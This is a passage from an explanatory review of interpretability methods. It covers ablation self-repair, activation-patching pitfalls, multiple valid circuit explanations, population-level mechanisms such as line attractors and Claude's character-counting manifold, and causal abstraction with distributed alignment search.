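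They also tested what two layers can be used for by stitching networks together. They fed the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another through a simple trained connection, and measured how much accuracy remained. When two layers were almost perfectly similar, the stitched network nearly always kept at least 95% of its accuracy. Many stitched networks did just as well when similarity was low, because they needed only task-relevant information, while the similarity score also counts everything else in the layer. Stitching often worked in one direction but not the other, so researchers need to test both directions.

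High similarity thus implies that two layers could support the same tasks. This is compatible with the earlier example of networks that share W₁ but give opposite outputs, because a stitched network's success shows what later layers could do with the activations, and each network's own later layers may do something else. It is also compatible with the easy and hard features, because two layers with a CKA of 0.995 can still differ in a feature that one of the networks depends on.

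Almudévar and Ortega studied only image networks trained on labelled data, none of them transformers, so these figures may not hold for language models. A researcher comparing how two language models represent truth could apply their approach. She could use ordinary text to learn a rotation between a layer in each model, use it to map the first model's truth direction into the second, and check whether it separates true statements from false ones there. If it does, she can push the second model's activations along that direction and see whether its answers change as the first model's did.

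## What can interventions and circuits get wrong?

Researchers test a decoded direction by changing it and observing the output, and they test circuits in much the same way. In both cases, they assume that the change in the output shows what the altered part was doing. But the rest of the network also responds to the intervention, which sometimes puts the network in a state that no real input would produce. Even a clear result may fit several explanations of how the network works.

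### When other components compensate

If an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, removing it should lower that logit by at least 0.5, and by more if later components also relied on it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing part of a network usually lowers the logit by less than this. They tested a seven-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, they ablated all the attention heads in layer 18, and the heads in layer 20 then raised the answer's logit by more than before. Some later MLP blocks that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it by less. In the middle layers, such reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

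Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when other heads are disabled. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random units and might lead a network to develop redundant components. But McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from token to token, and for some tokens the model did better without the head.

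Some self-repair comes from rescaling. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions are scaled up. Suppose the components contribute 10 to a logit, 0.5 of it from one head, and removing that head reduces the divisor from 1 to 0.98. The logit becomes 9.5/0.98, or about 9.7, so it falls by 0.3 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, which happens without any other component taking over the head's function.

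Researchers have found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that it is this kind of cancelling. They gave four language models true and false statements and found, in each model, one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then turned these neurons' signal down in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through a neutral value (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite statement (λ = −1). A backup that switches on after damage should do nothing until the signal has fallen far enough. Most of the later units they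 measured changed in proportion to the signal instead:

contribution = own + γλ

A unit with own = 1 and γ = −3 lowers the right answer's margin by 2 in the intact model and raises it by 1 once the signal is neutral. The unit follows the same linear rule in both cases, but someone who saw only the ablated model would mistake it for a backup.

Of the 81 units and directions that the main neurons could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the 81 because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere in the models. The straight-line fits are better evidence than these proportions, because lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. That accuracy would be surprising if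 the units responded only to damage. Zero or mean ablation sets the signal strength, λ, to a value that depends on the prompt, so two ablations of the same neuron may remove different amounts of signal.

Partial compensation does limited harm when the goal is to find circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that a circuit only has to include the important components, and the most important ones stand out even when the measured effect is a fraction of the true one. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified. Ablating possible substitutes together also helps. Hu and colleagues describe a version of this test in mice that had to hold a planned movement in mind. A motor area's planning activity soon recovered when experimenters briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move.

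### Birds that lose their song and get it back

Compensation makes a component look less important than it is. Silencing part of a brain can instead make that part look more important than it is. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues showed this in zebra finches in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015). They studied Nif, a small area that sends signals to HVC, the region thought to control the timing of the song. When they silenced Nif in five birds with a drug, the birds soon sang, but their songs resembled a young bird's babbling. In another five birds, they destroyed Nif permanently. These birds first sang again two days later, and their songs were much as before.

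A finch can evidently sing its song without Nif. The babbling probably occurred because HVC had adjusted to a steady input from Nif and could not work properly when that input suddenly stopped. To check this, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side in other birds while recording from HVC. HVC activity dropped at once, and the first songs were often badly degraded. By the second day the song was back to normal, and HVC activity during singing had regained its earlier pattern. Much of that pattern returned overnight, so practice is unlikely to explain the recovery.

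Rats showed a similar discrepancy. Temporarily silencing their motor cortex ruined a learned sequence of lever presses, but rats that had permanently lost the same area could still perform the sequence well. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised by such differences. In his view, the brain works on several time scales, so any one manipulation may show only part of what is happening.

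A finch's brain readjusts over hours or days after part of it is silenced, but a language model's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further. Self-repair happens within a single pass through the layers, and after that an ablated model remains like the bird just after silencing. Ablation can therefore also make a component look too important. Later layers may fail because they have lost an input they had adapted to, even if that input carried nothing relevant to the task. Briefly training the ablated model would be the closest equivalent of letting the bird recover, although the model might then learn a new solution.

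### Unnatural activity and unstable scores

Ablation often puts a network into states that no input produces, and training does not optimize the network's behavior in those states. Rushing and Nanda set the output of a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, to zero. This sometimes raised the right token's logit even when the head had been helping, purely because of the rescaling of the residual stream.

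Patching in activations from a real run is safer, but it can still produce an unnatural mixture. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) copied the activations at two key words from one film review into another with the opposite verdict. In one model, this shifted the answer about 1.2 times as much as replacing the entire review did. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the rescaling factor fixed, patching single paths instead of whole components, or avoiding zero ablation.

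Faithfulness scores for whole circuits have the same problems and some of their own. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices researchers make when computing such a score: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, which values to substitute, at which tokens to substitute them, whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. The paper compares seven earlier studies and finds no two that made the same six choices. Varying the choices for published circuits often changed the scores considerably.

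A circuit's score can depend heavily on whether a researcher ablates components or connections. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference directly and 1 through head B, and a researcher proposes the circuit A → B → output. Ablating every component except A and B leaves A's direct connection to the output intact, so the circuit scores 4/4, or 100%. Ablating every connection outside the proposed circuit removes that direct connection, so the score is 1/4, or 25%. Wang and colleagues described their circuit for choosing between two names in terms of connections, but tested it by ablating components.

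The two scores in this example measure different things, so neither is wrong. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. A score of 87% means little to a reader who doesn't know the method, and two circuits' scores are comparable only if the researchers tested both the same way.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Since a network may represent a feature as a direction in activation space, researchers often patch one direction and leave the rest of a component's activation unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a single direction can change the answer through a pathway the network does not normally use.

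Two units are enough to see how. The first unit differs between two inputs, but no later component reads it. Later components do read the second unit, but it is 0 for both inputs. Let the activations be (−1, 0) for the input under study and (1, 0) for the other one. Copying the whole state across changes only the first unit, so the output stays the same. Now patch only along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The two states differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along v is

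((2, 0)·v) v = √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1)

Adding (1, 1) to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second unit is now 1, a value it didn't have for either input, and the output changes. The diagonal direction combines the first unit, which differs between the inputs, with the second unit, which affects the output.

Methods that look for whichever direction changes the answer tend to find such diagonals. One such method is distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces a desired answer. Makelov and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small's choice between two names, using pairs of sentences with the names in opposite orders. They searched for directions in one MLP block, which contributes little to this task, and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A 100% reduction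 means the two names have equal logits on average.

| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP block, patching along the learned direction removed nearly half of the difference, although patching the whole block slightly favoured the right name. Most of the learned direction's effect disappeared after removing the part that doesn't influence the block's output. Many directions in the block's activations have no such influence, because the block has 3,072 units but writes to only 768 dimensions. The direction learned in the residual stream passed the same test, and further experiments supported it.

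Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these results as facts about distributed representations and argue that Makelov and colleagues' test can reject a genuine direction. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, in which an input x produces the hidden activations (x, 0, x). The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x, and the signal runs through h₃. Patching h₃ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cannot affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched with the second part alone, the output rose only to 1.8.

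This argument depends on the second part being shorter than 1. If we stretch it to length 1, as the usual patching formula requires, the output reaches 5 and h₃ passes the test. But the suspect diagonal through h₁ and h₂ then passes too, because the output depends on only one direction and whatever remains must lie along it. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this case, since rotating the hidden layer can swap the two directions' roles.

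Wu and colleagues' other, stronger objection is that the learned direction in the MLP block changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of sentences, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the logit difference matters even if it cannot reverse the answer alone.

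Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest a simpler check, comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of patching a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. So if one direction has a larger effect than the whole state, the other directions must have a combined effect of the opposite sign. In their two-dimensional example, the states differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the output responds to activations with weights w = (1, 1). Patching along a direction d of length 1 has an effect of (w·d)(Δ·d), and patching the whole state has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.21. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole state because patching along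 it also changes the second unit, which is the same in both states.

In six small language models, intervening on directions trained in the usual way had a significantly larger effect than intervening on the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Most of this excess came from the training objective, which rewards larger effects. At the last step before the output, the median effect of these directions was 1.6 to 3 times that of replacing the entire input, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, the typical error was about 3%.

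Comparing a direction with the whole state could still miss two genuine signals that cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues thought this implausible because nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would need such a pair.

### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standards of circuit research guarantee a unique explanation. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. A single algorithm could also match different subspaces.

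One circuit can have two readings. In the small exclusive-or network with two ReLU units, one unit is active when at least one input is 1. A researcher will say that this unit detects "at least one" if they take activity to mean "yes", or "neither" if they take inactivity to mean "yes". Both readings predict the same activations, so no intervention can distinguish them.

Those readings differ only in their labels. Rival circuits matter more in practice, because editing one may leave the other active. Any explanation that keeps making correct predictions may be good enough for predicting or controlling a network, but that is not enough to claim that it describes the algorithm the network uses.

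Researchers who test an algorithm against a network also have to choose a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables, so that they can change a variable by changing the corresponding activations. Sutter and colleagues (2025), whose result on random networks came up in the discussion of probes, proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers can match almost any network to any algorithm if they may use any function as the mapping. In their experiments, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for choosing between two names, although the models could not do that task.

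This is possible because the mapping itself can perform the computation. In the exclusive-or network, the first hidden layer only copies the inputs. A researcher can map (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, z), where z is the exclusive-or of h₁ and h₂. Each pair (h₁, z) corresponds to exactly one pair (h₁, h₂), so she can set z to 1 by choosing the right h₂. The output then changes just as it would if the first layer had computed z. She might therefore credit that layer with a calculation that only her mapping and the later layers perform.

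Like a complex probe, a flexible mapping can learn an algorithm that the network does not run. Intervening doesn't solve this, because the same mapping determines which activations to change. The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, but this assumes that the network represents the variables linearly, and it may still not be enough. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues observed that a linear mapping can score higher than the network's own accuracy, perhaps because the mapping has learned some of the task. Trying the same procedure on random networks and testing the mapping on new kinds of input give some protection.

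### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of them, so nobody can test every candidate circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether a cleverer method could avoid such an exhaustive search. They proved that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, including finding the smallest set of units that gives the network's answer by itself. Many versions remain hard even when an approximate solution is enough.

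These results rest on standard but unproved assumptions, such as P ≠ NP. If P ≠ NP, no method can find the smallest circuit in every network in time polynomial in the network's size. This is a worst-case result, so trained networks may be much easier to search than the ones in the proofs, and a search can do well on most of them without succeeding on all.

Some less ambitious goals are easy. A researcher can find a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it needs by removing units one at a time until the answer changes, then putting the last one back. She can also run any proposed circuit on her examples to see whether it reproduces the behaviour. She usually can't establish that no smaller or quite different circuit would do as well, so it is safer to describe a circuit only as the smallest one found.

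### From mattering to doing

An intervention that changes a network's answer shows that the altered part matters, but not what that part does. Hu and colleagues call whether a part matters its causal relevance, and what it does its causal role. The supposed "Donkey Kong transistors" in the microprocessor study were causally relevant to the game, but running that game was not their role.

To find a component's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation it might perform and working out what should change, and what should stay the same, under different interventions. Suppose ablating one attention head makes a model unreliable on "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. True or false?" The head might carry the name of the city, the truth of the statement, or merely the fact that the question calls for "True" or "False". Ablation can't distinguish these possibilities, but replacing the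 head's output with its output from two other statements can:

| What the head carries | Answer after patching from "Oslo is the capital of Norway" | Answer after patching from "Porto is the capital of Portugal" |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the city | "False" | "False" |
| Whether the statement is true | "True" | "False" |
| That the question is true-or-false | "True" | "True" |

A head may also carry several kinds of information at once, as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small do, so a researcher may need more pairs of statements that differ in only one kind of information.

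## Can a pattern across many units be a mechanism?

Population decoding, like circuit analysis, can find causes and not only correlations. In the Othello experiments, pushing activations along decoded directions changed the moves that the network predicted. Whether such a pattern can explain a computation is a harder question, because an explanation must also include how the network forms the pattern and what later steps do with it. The most detailed attempts concern a decision task for monkeys and the way a language model breaks lines of text.

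### Selective units and important units

Many neurons in prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports flexible behaviour, have mixed selectivity, meaning that their activity depends on several aspects of a task at once. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) could still decode task variables from the population after excluding the neurons individually selective for them.

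Two units can together carry a variable that neither carries alone. Suppose a task has two variables, a and b, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. One unit copies b, and the other computes the exclusive-or of a and b. Neither unit alone gives any information about a, but a is 1 exactly when the two units differ. A large population can also carry a variable when each unit's preference for it is too weak to count as selective.

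The exclusive-or unit is an extreme case of nonlinear mixing, because changing b reverses the effect of a. Real neurons may show less nonlinear mixing than the theory suggests. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas.

In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance. Lindsay cites Morcos and colleagues (2018), among others, and concludes that the tuning of single units matters far less to performance than neuroscientists' interest in it would suggest. Strong selectivity sometimes goes with worse performance.

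Some selective units do affect a network's behaviour, though. Hu and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Bau and colleagues found units with recognisable meanings and changed what the network did by manipulating them. So we can't tell from a unit's selectivity alone whether the network depends on it.

### Modules that are not groups of units

Neuroscientists use a test called double dissociation to find out whether two functions rely on separate machinery. Damage to one part of the brain impairs one function and spares the other, while damage to a different part does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied this test to subspaces.

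Suppose a network needs the number a for one task and b for another, and its two units hold a + b and a − b. Setting either unit to zero spoils both tasks. But if a = 3 and b = 1, the activations are (4, 2), and removing the part along the direction (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), which erases a and keeps b. Removing the part along (1, −1) instead leaves (3, 3), which erases b and keeps a. The network therefore has two separate modules, each of which is a direction across both units rather than a group of units.

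Saha and colleagues looked for such modules in recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another so that activity develops over time. Each network had 256 units and learned 11 tasks. The main comparison was between two tasks with no computation in common. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The researchers trained a split of the activation space so that each part contained enough information for one task. They then removed each part in turn while the network was running and computed

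score = (smaller intended drop in accuracy) − (larger unintended drop)

with negative results counted as 0. If the intended drops are 50 and 60 percentage points and the unintended ones are 5 and 10, the score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The researchers tested networks with two nonlinear functions. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh squeezes every activation between −1 and 1.

| How the activity is split | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
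|---|---|---|
| Into groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Into subspaces at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Into subspaces at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Removing the right subspace from the tanh networks impairs one task far more than the other, but someone who examined only individual units would conclude that these networks have no modules.

A flexible enough search might create modules that the network doesn't have, much as a flexible mapping can match a network to an algorithm it doesn't run. Several controls provide evidence against this. For pairs of tasks that share a computation, no split scored above 0.052. In a separate set of networks, learned splits scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random splits that stretched the space equally and 0.01 for splits learned from shuffled labels.

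The paper's causal evidence covers only the small recurrent networks. Its abstract says that content and style in image models, and syntax and semantics in language models, also dissociate under ablation, but the researchers did no ablations in those models. They checked whether the nearest neighbours of an image or sentence in each subspace shared the expected property, which is evidence about what one can decode.

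### Choosing between motion and colour

An ablation test can show that a subspace matters to a task, but it doesn't explain how the network performs the task. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues proposed an explanation of how a network makes one kind of decision. They trained two monkeys on a version of the moving-dots task in which the dots were also coloured. On each trial, a cue indicated whether the monkey should report the direction of motion or the main colour, so the same dots could require opposite answers.

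Almost all of the 388 single neurons and 1,014 sites where signals from several neurons could be combined showed mixed selectivity. Mante and colleagues therefore analysed the population's path through state space. They used regression to find one direction each for motion, colour, context and the upcoming choice. As evidence accumulated, the activity moved along the choice direction, while motion and colour pushed it sideways along their own directions.

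The recordings did not fit the widely accepted theory that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches prefrontal cortex. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore pushed activity further along the direction that encoded motion than moderate motion it was supposed to report, yet the ignored motion hardly affected its choice. The directions encoding motion and choice also stayed much the same in both contexts, which ruled out the idea that the brain selects an input by turning one direction towards the other. The colour results supported the same conclusions in one monkey but were unclear in the other.

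The researchers trained an artificial recurrent network on a similar task and analysed its dynamics to find out what else could select the right input. With the inputs switched off, the network has a row of fixed points, or states where its activity doesn't change, that form an approximate line attractor. Activity pushed off the line soon returns to it, but activity pushed along the line stays at its new position, so that position can store the evidence so far.

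Where the activity lands when it falls back depends on another direction, called the selection vector. Near a fixed point, a brief input u eventually moves the activity along the line by

(s · u) r

where r is the direction of the line and s is the selection vector, scaled so that s · r = 1.

In a made-up example with two dimensions, the line runs along r = (1, 0). A pulse of motion, u = (1, 1), takes the activity from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in both contexts. When motion is relevant, s = (1, 1), so s · u = 2 and the activity settles at (2, 0). When colour is relevant, s = (1, −1), so s · u = 0 and the activity returns to (0, 0). The input has the same immediate effect in both contexts, but the network keeps it only when motion is relevant.

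The network's weights produce these dynamics. In the example, the second coordinate always decays to zero. The first coordinate gains what the second loses when motion is relevant, and loses the same amount when colour is relevant. The cue switches between the two without changing any weights, by moving the activity to another region of state space, where the units' nonlinear functions respond differently to the same inputs.

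The line attractor and selection vector closely predicted how the artificial network responded to brief pulses. The evidence that monkeys use this mechanism is weaker, because Mante and colleagues did not intervene on the monkeys' neurons. They relied on the resemblance between the network's activity and the recordings, which other models can also resemble. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) found two mechanisms that fitted prefrontal activity equally well, one in which the recurrent dynamics changed with context and one in which the inputs changed slightly. *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making* describes a model that matched each of its units to a recorded neuron and had a grid of fixed points instead of a line.

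A single fixed choice direction may also be too simple a description. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* that the population code changes during a decision, from steady accumulation to rotation.

Saha and colleagues trained their own networks on the motion and colour task. Single directions fitted by regression explained about 77% of the variation in motion and 76% in colour, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Removing a 15-dimensional subspace for motion lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%. This suggests that directions fitted to recordings can miss most of what a network depends on. It doesn't refute the line attractor, which Mante and colleagues derived from their network's dynamics.

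### Counting characters

Researchers can test an explanation based on geometry more directly in a language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how long the earlier lines were and whether the next word will fit. In the main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", takes up ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break.

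Gurnee and colleagues first used an attribution graph to find ten features for the number of characters so far, each active over a range such as 35–55 or 45–65. Usually about two were active at once, which suggested that the features marked points on a continuous curve. The researchers then averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contained 95% of the variation among these averages, and in those dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve. A linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), but its accuracy was not evidence that the model stores the count on a curve.

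The curve lets an attention head compare the count with the line width by taking the inner product of a query and a key. If the count and the width were each represented by a single number, the inner product would be a multiple of count times width, which rises steadily as the line gets longer and doesn't peak near the end.

The comparison works if counts and widths are placed on a circle. If each character takes up 2 degrees, a count of 42 lies at 84 degrees and a width of 50 at 100 degrees. A head that rotates every count forward by 16 degrees lines up these two vectors. The inner product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so after this rotation it is largest when eight characters remain. The same rotation also lines up a count of 72 with a width of 80.

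Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads whose query and key weights turn it this way. These heads attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One head responds similarly whether 5 or 17 characters remain, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Later in the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues drew this boundary from average activations and tested it on real text, where it ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91% of the time.

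Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also replaced one count with another:

x′ = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here x is the activation vector, μ₄₂ is the average vector for a count of 42, and μ_c is the average for a chosen count c. This intervention changed whether the model broke the line, even when the researchers altered only the six dimensions.

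The explanation also covers how the model forms the curve. Several attention heads in the first layer each estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies close to a straight line, but the outputs add up to a curve. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and heads in the next layer make the estimate more accurate.

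T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights. The stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, had smooth, ordered curves, while GPT-2's was less regular. GPT-2 was also poor at breaking lines. Even its largest version was right only 19.7% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The layer where a probe decoded the count best ranged from 3 to 18.

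T-Tech also reports that the curve turns clockwise in some models and anticlockwise in others. The difference is probably meaningless, because principal component analysis doesn't fix the sign of its axes, and flipping one axis reverses the turn. More importantly, T-Tech did not intervene on the models and used only lines of 150 characters. Its results show that curved representations of the count are common, but not that other models rotate them to find the end of a line.

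### Which level explains the computation?

A defender of circuits can accept these findings and still deny that the geometry is the mechanism. A trajectory or curve summarises activations, but the weights produce them. The same activity can also lead to opposite outputs if later weights differ. Both case studies give this argument some support. Mante and colleagues could describe the selection vector precisely only in the artificial network, where they knew the weights. In the monkeys they had only recordings, and several mechanisms remained possible. Likewise, the claim that Claude's attention heads rotate the curve comes from analysing those heads' weights.

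Defenders of population-level explanations answer that a full list of weights would hide the regularity that needs explaining. Mante and colleagues explained their network's main behaviour with a line attractor and a selection vector, neither of which exists in any single unit. The parts may also vary more than the pattern they form. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders find different individual features but similar subspaces.

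The geometry of a network's activity isn't always stable, however. Braun and colleagues rearranged a network's hidden activity into a picture of elephants without changing its answers. Lindsay describes a comparison of recurrent networks in which the geometry of the representations depended on details unrelated to the task, while some features of the dynamics gave more consistent insight into the computation. Circuits can be stable too. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes, even when different components carried it out.

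The neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis offer one way to reconcile the two positions. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* illustrates them with a cash register. The register's function is to add. Its algorithm might be to add decimal digits from the right and carry. Gears or silicon could implement that algorithm. In these terms, the line attractor and the rotating curve describe algorithms, while the attention heads and weights implement them.

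Findings at one level can constrain explanations at another. With its attention weights fixed, a head can only combine its inputs linearly, so a single head can't bend a straight representation into a curve. This is why Claude needs several heads to build its representation of the count. In the other direction, Gurnee and colleagues knew what to look for in the weights of the boundary heads because they knew about the curve.

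Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of level as a hypothesis. Someone who finds a selective unit should check whether the rest of the population could support the computation without it, and someone who finds a population pattern should check whether a few components are enough to explain the behaviour.

Gurnee and colleagues found the geometric account of counting simpler than a long list of features and connections, but it took a lot of the researchers' time. It also required knowing the right variable, which was easier in this case because the characters in a line can be counted and the counts put in order. Most concepts in a language model have no obvious scale, so a list of features may be the best description of them available for now.

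## How can decoding and circuit analysis be combined?

Researchers had to connect decoding and circuit analysis by hand to explain how Claude counts characters, but some methods combine the two by design. Distributed alignment search tests whether subspaces of a network's activity behave like the variables of a proposed algorithm. Concept-targeted attribution traces a circuit back from a probe, and the Jacobian lens decodes an activation by its average effect on the model's later output.

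### Testing a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. Giving the same answers is not enough, because different algorithms can do that. Changing a variable in the algorithm must also have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. For every input x and every change i to the network,

τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x))

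Here Nᵢ(x) is the network's state after the change, A is the algorithm, and τ translates inputs, states and changes into the algorithm's terms. Changing the network and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

Suppose a network computes (a + b) × c. One algorithm adds a and b, stores the sum, and multiplies it by c. Another computes a × c and b × c and adds the products. Both always give the same answer, but only the first has a variable for a + b.

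Suppose the network has two hidden units, h₁ = s + c and h₂ = s − c, and outputs (h₁² − h₂²)/4, which equals s × c. The researcher takes a base input, (1 + 2) × 2 = 6, and a source input, (2 + 3) × 1 = 5. If the network uses the first algorithm, replacing the base's sum with the source's should change the output to (2 + 3) × 2 = 10.

The activations are (5, 1) for the base and (6, 4) for the source. Copying the first unit's activation from the source to the base gives (6, 1), and the output becomes (36 − 1)/4 = 8.75 instead of the predicted 10. Since h₁ + h₂ = 2s, s is encoded along the direction (1, 1). Separating the part of each vector along this direction gives (3, 3) + (2, −2) for the base and (5, 5) + (1, −1) for the source. Replacing only the base's (3, 3) with the source's (5, 5) gives (7, 3), and the output is (49 − 9)/4 = 10, as predicted.

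Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If the sum is 3 or 5 and c is 1 or 2, there are four combinations and 16 pairs of base and source, including each combination paired with itself. Swapping the first unit gives the predicted output only when base and source are the same, so its interchange accuracy is 4/16, or 25%. Swapping the part along (1, 1) gives the predicted output for all 16 pairs, or 100%.

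The second algorithm does not describe this network. The inputs (1 + 2) × 2 and (2 + 1) × 2 produce identical activations in the hidden layer, although a × c is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, so no part of that layer can hold a × c.

### Learning the subspace

In a trained network, nobody knows the right direction in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search to learn it. The method has these steps:

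1. Write down an algorithm with named variables, and choose a layer of the network.
2. Start with some rotation R of the layer's activation space, and assign a number of the rotated coordinates to each variable.
3. Run a base and a source input, rotate both activation vectors, copy the variable's coordinates from source to base, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.
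5. Measure the interchange accuracy, preferably on new pairs of inputs.

For one variable, the third step computes

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source)

where P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and P₀ keeps the rest. Unlike a probe, which learns to predict a variable, R learns to make swaps have the right effect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds that some coordinates should be left over for activity that has no bearing on the behaviour. The original method also required researchers to choose how many coordinates each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) lets training choose the number, and applies the method to Alpaca, a language model that follows instructions.

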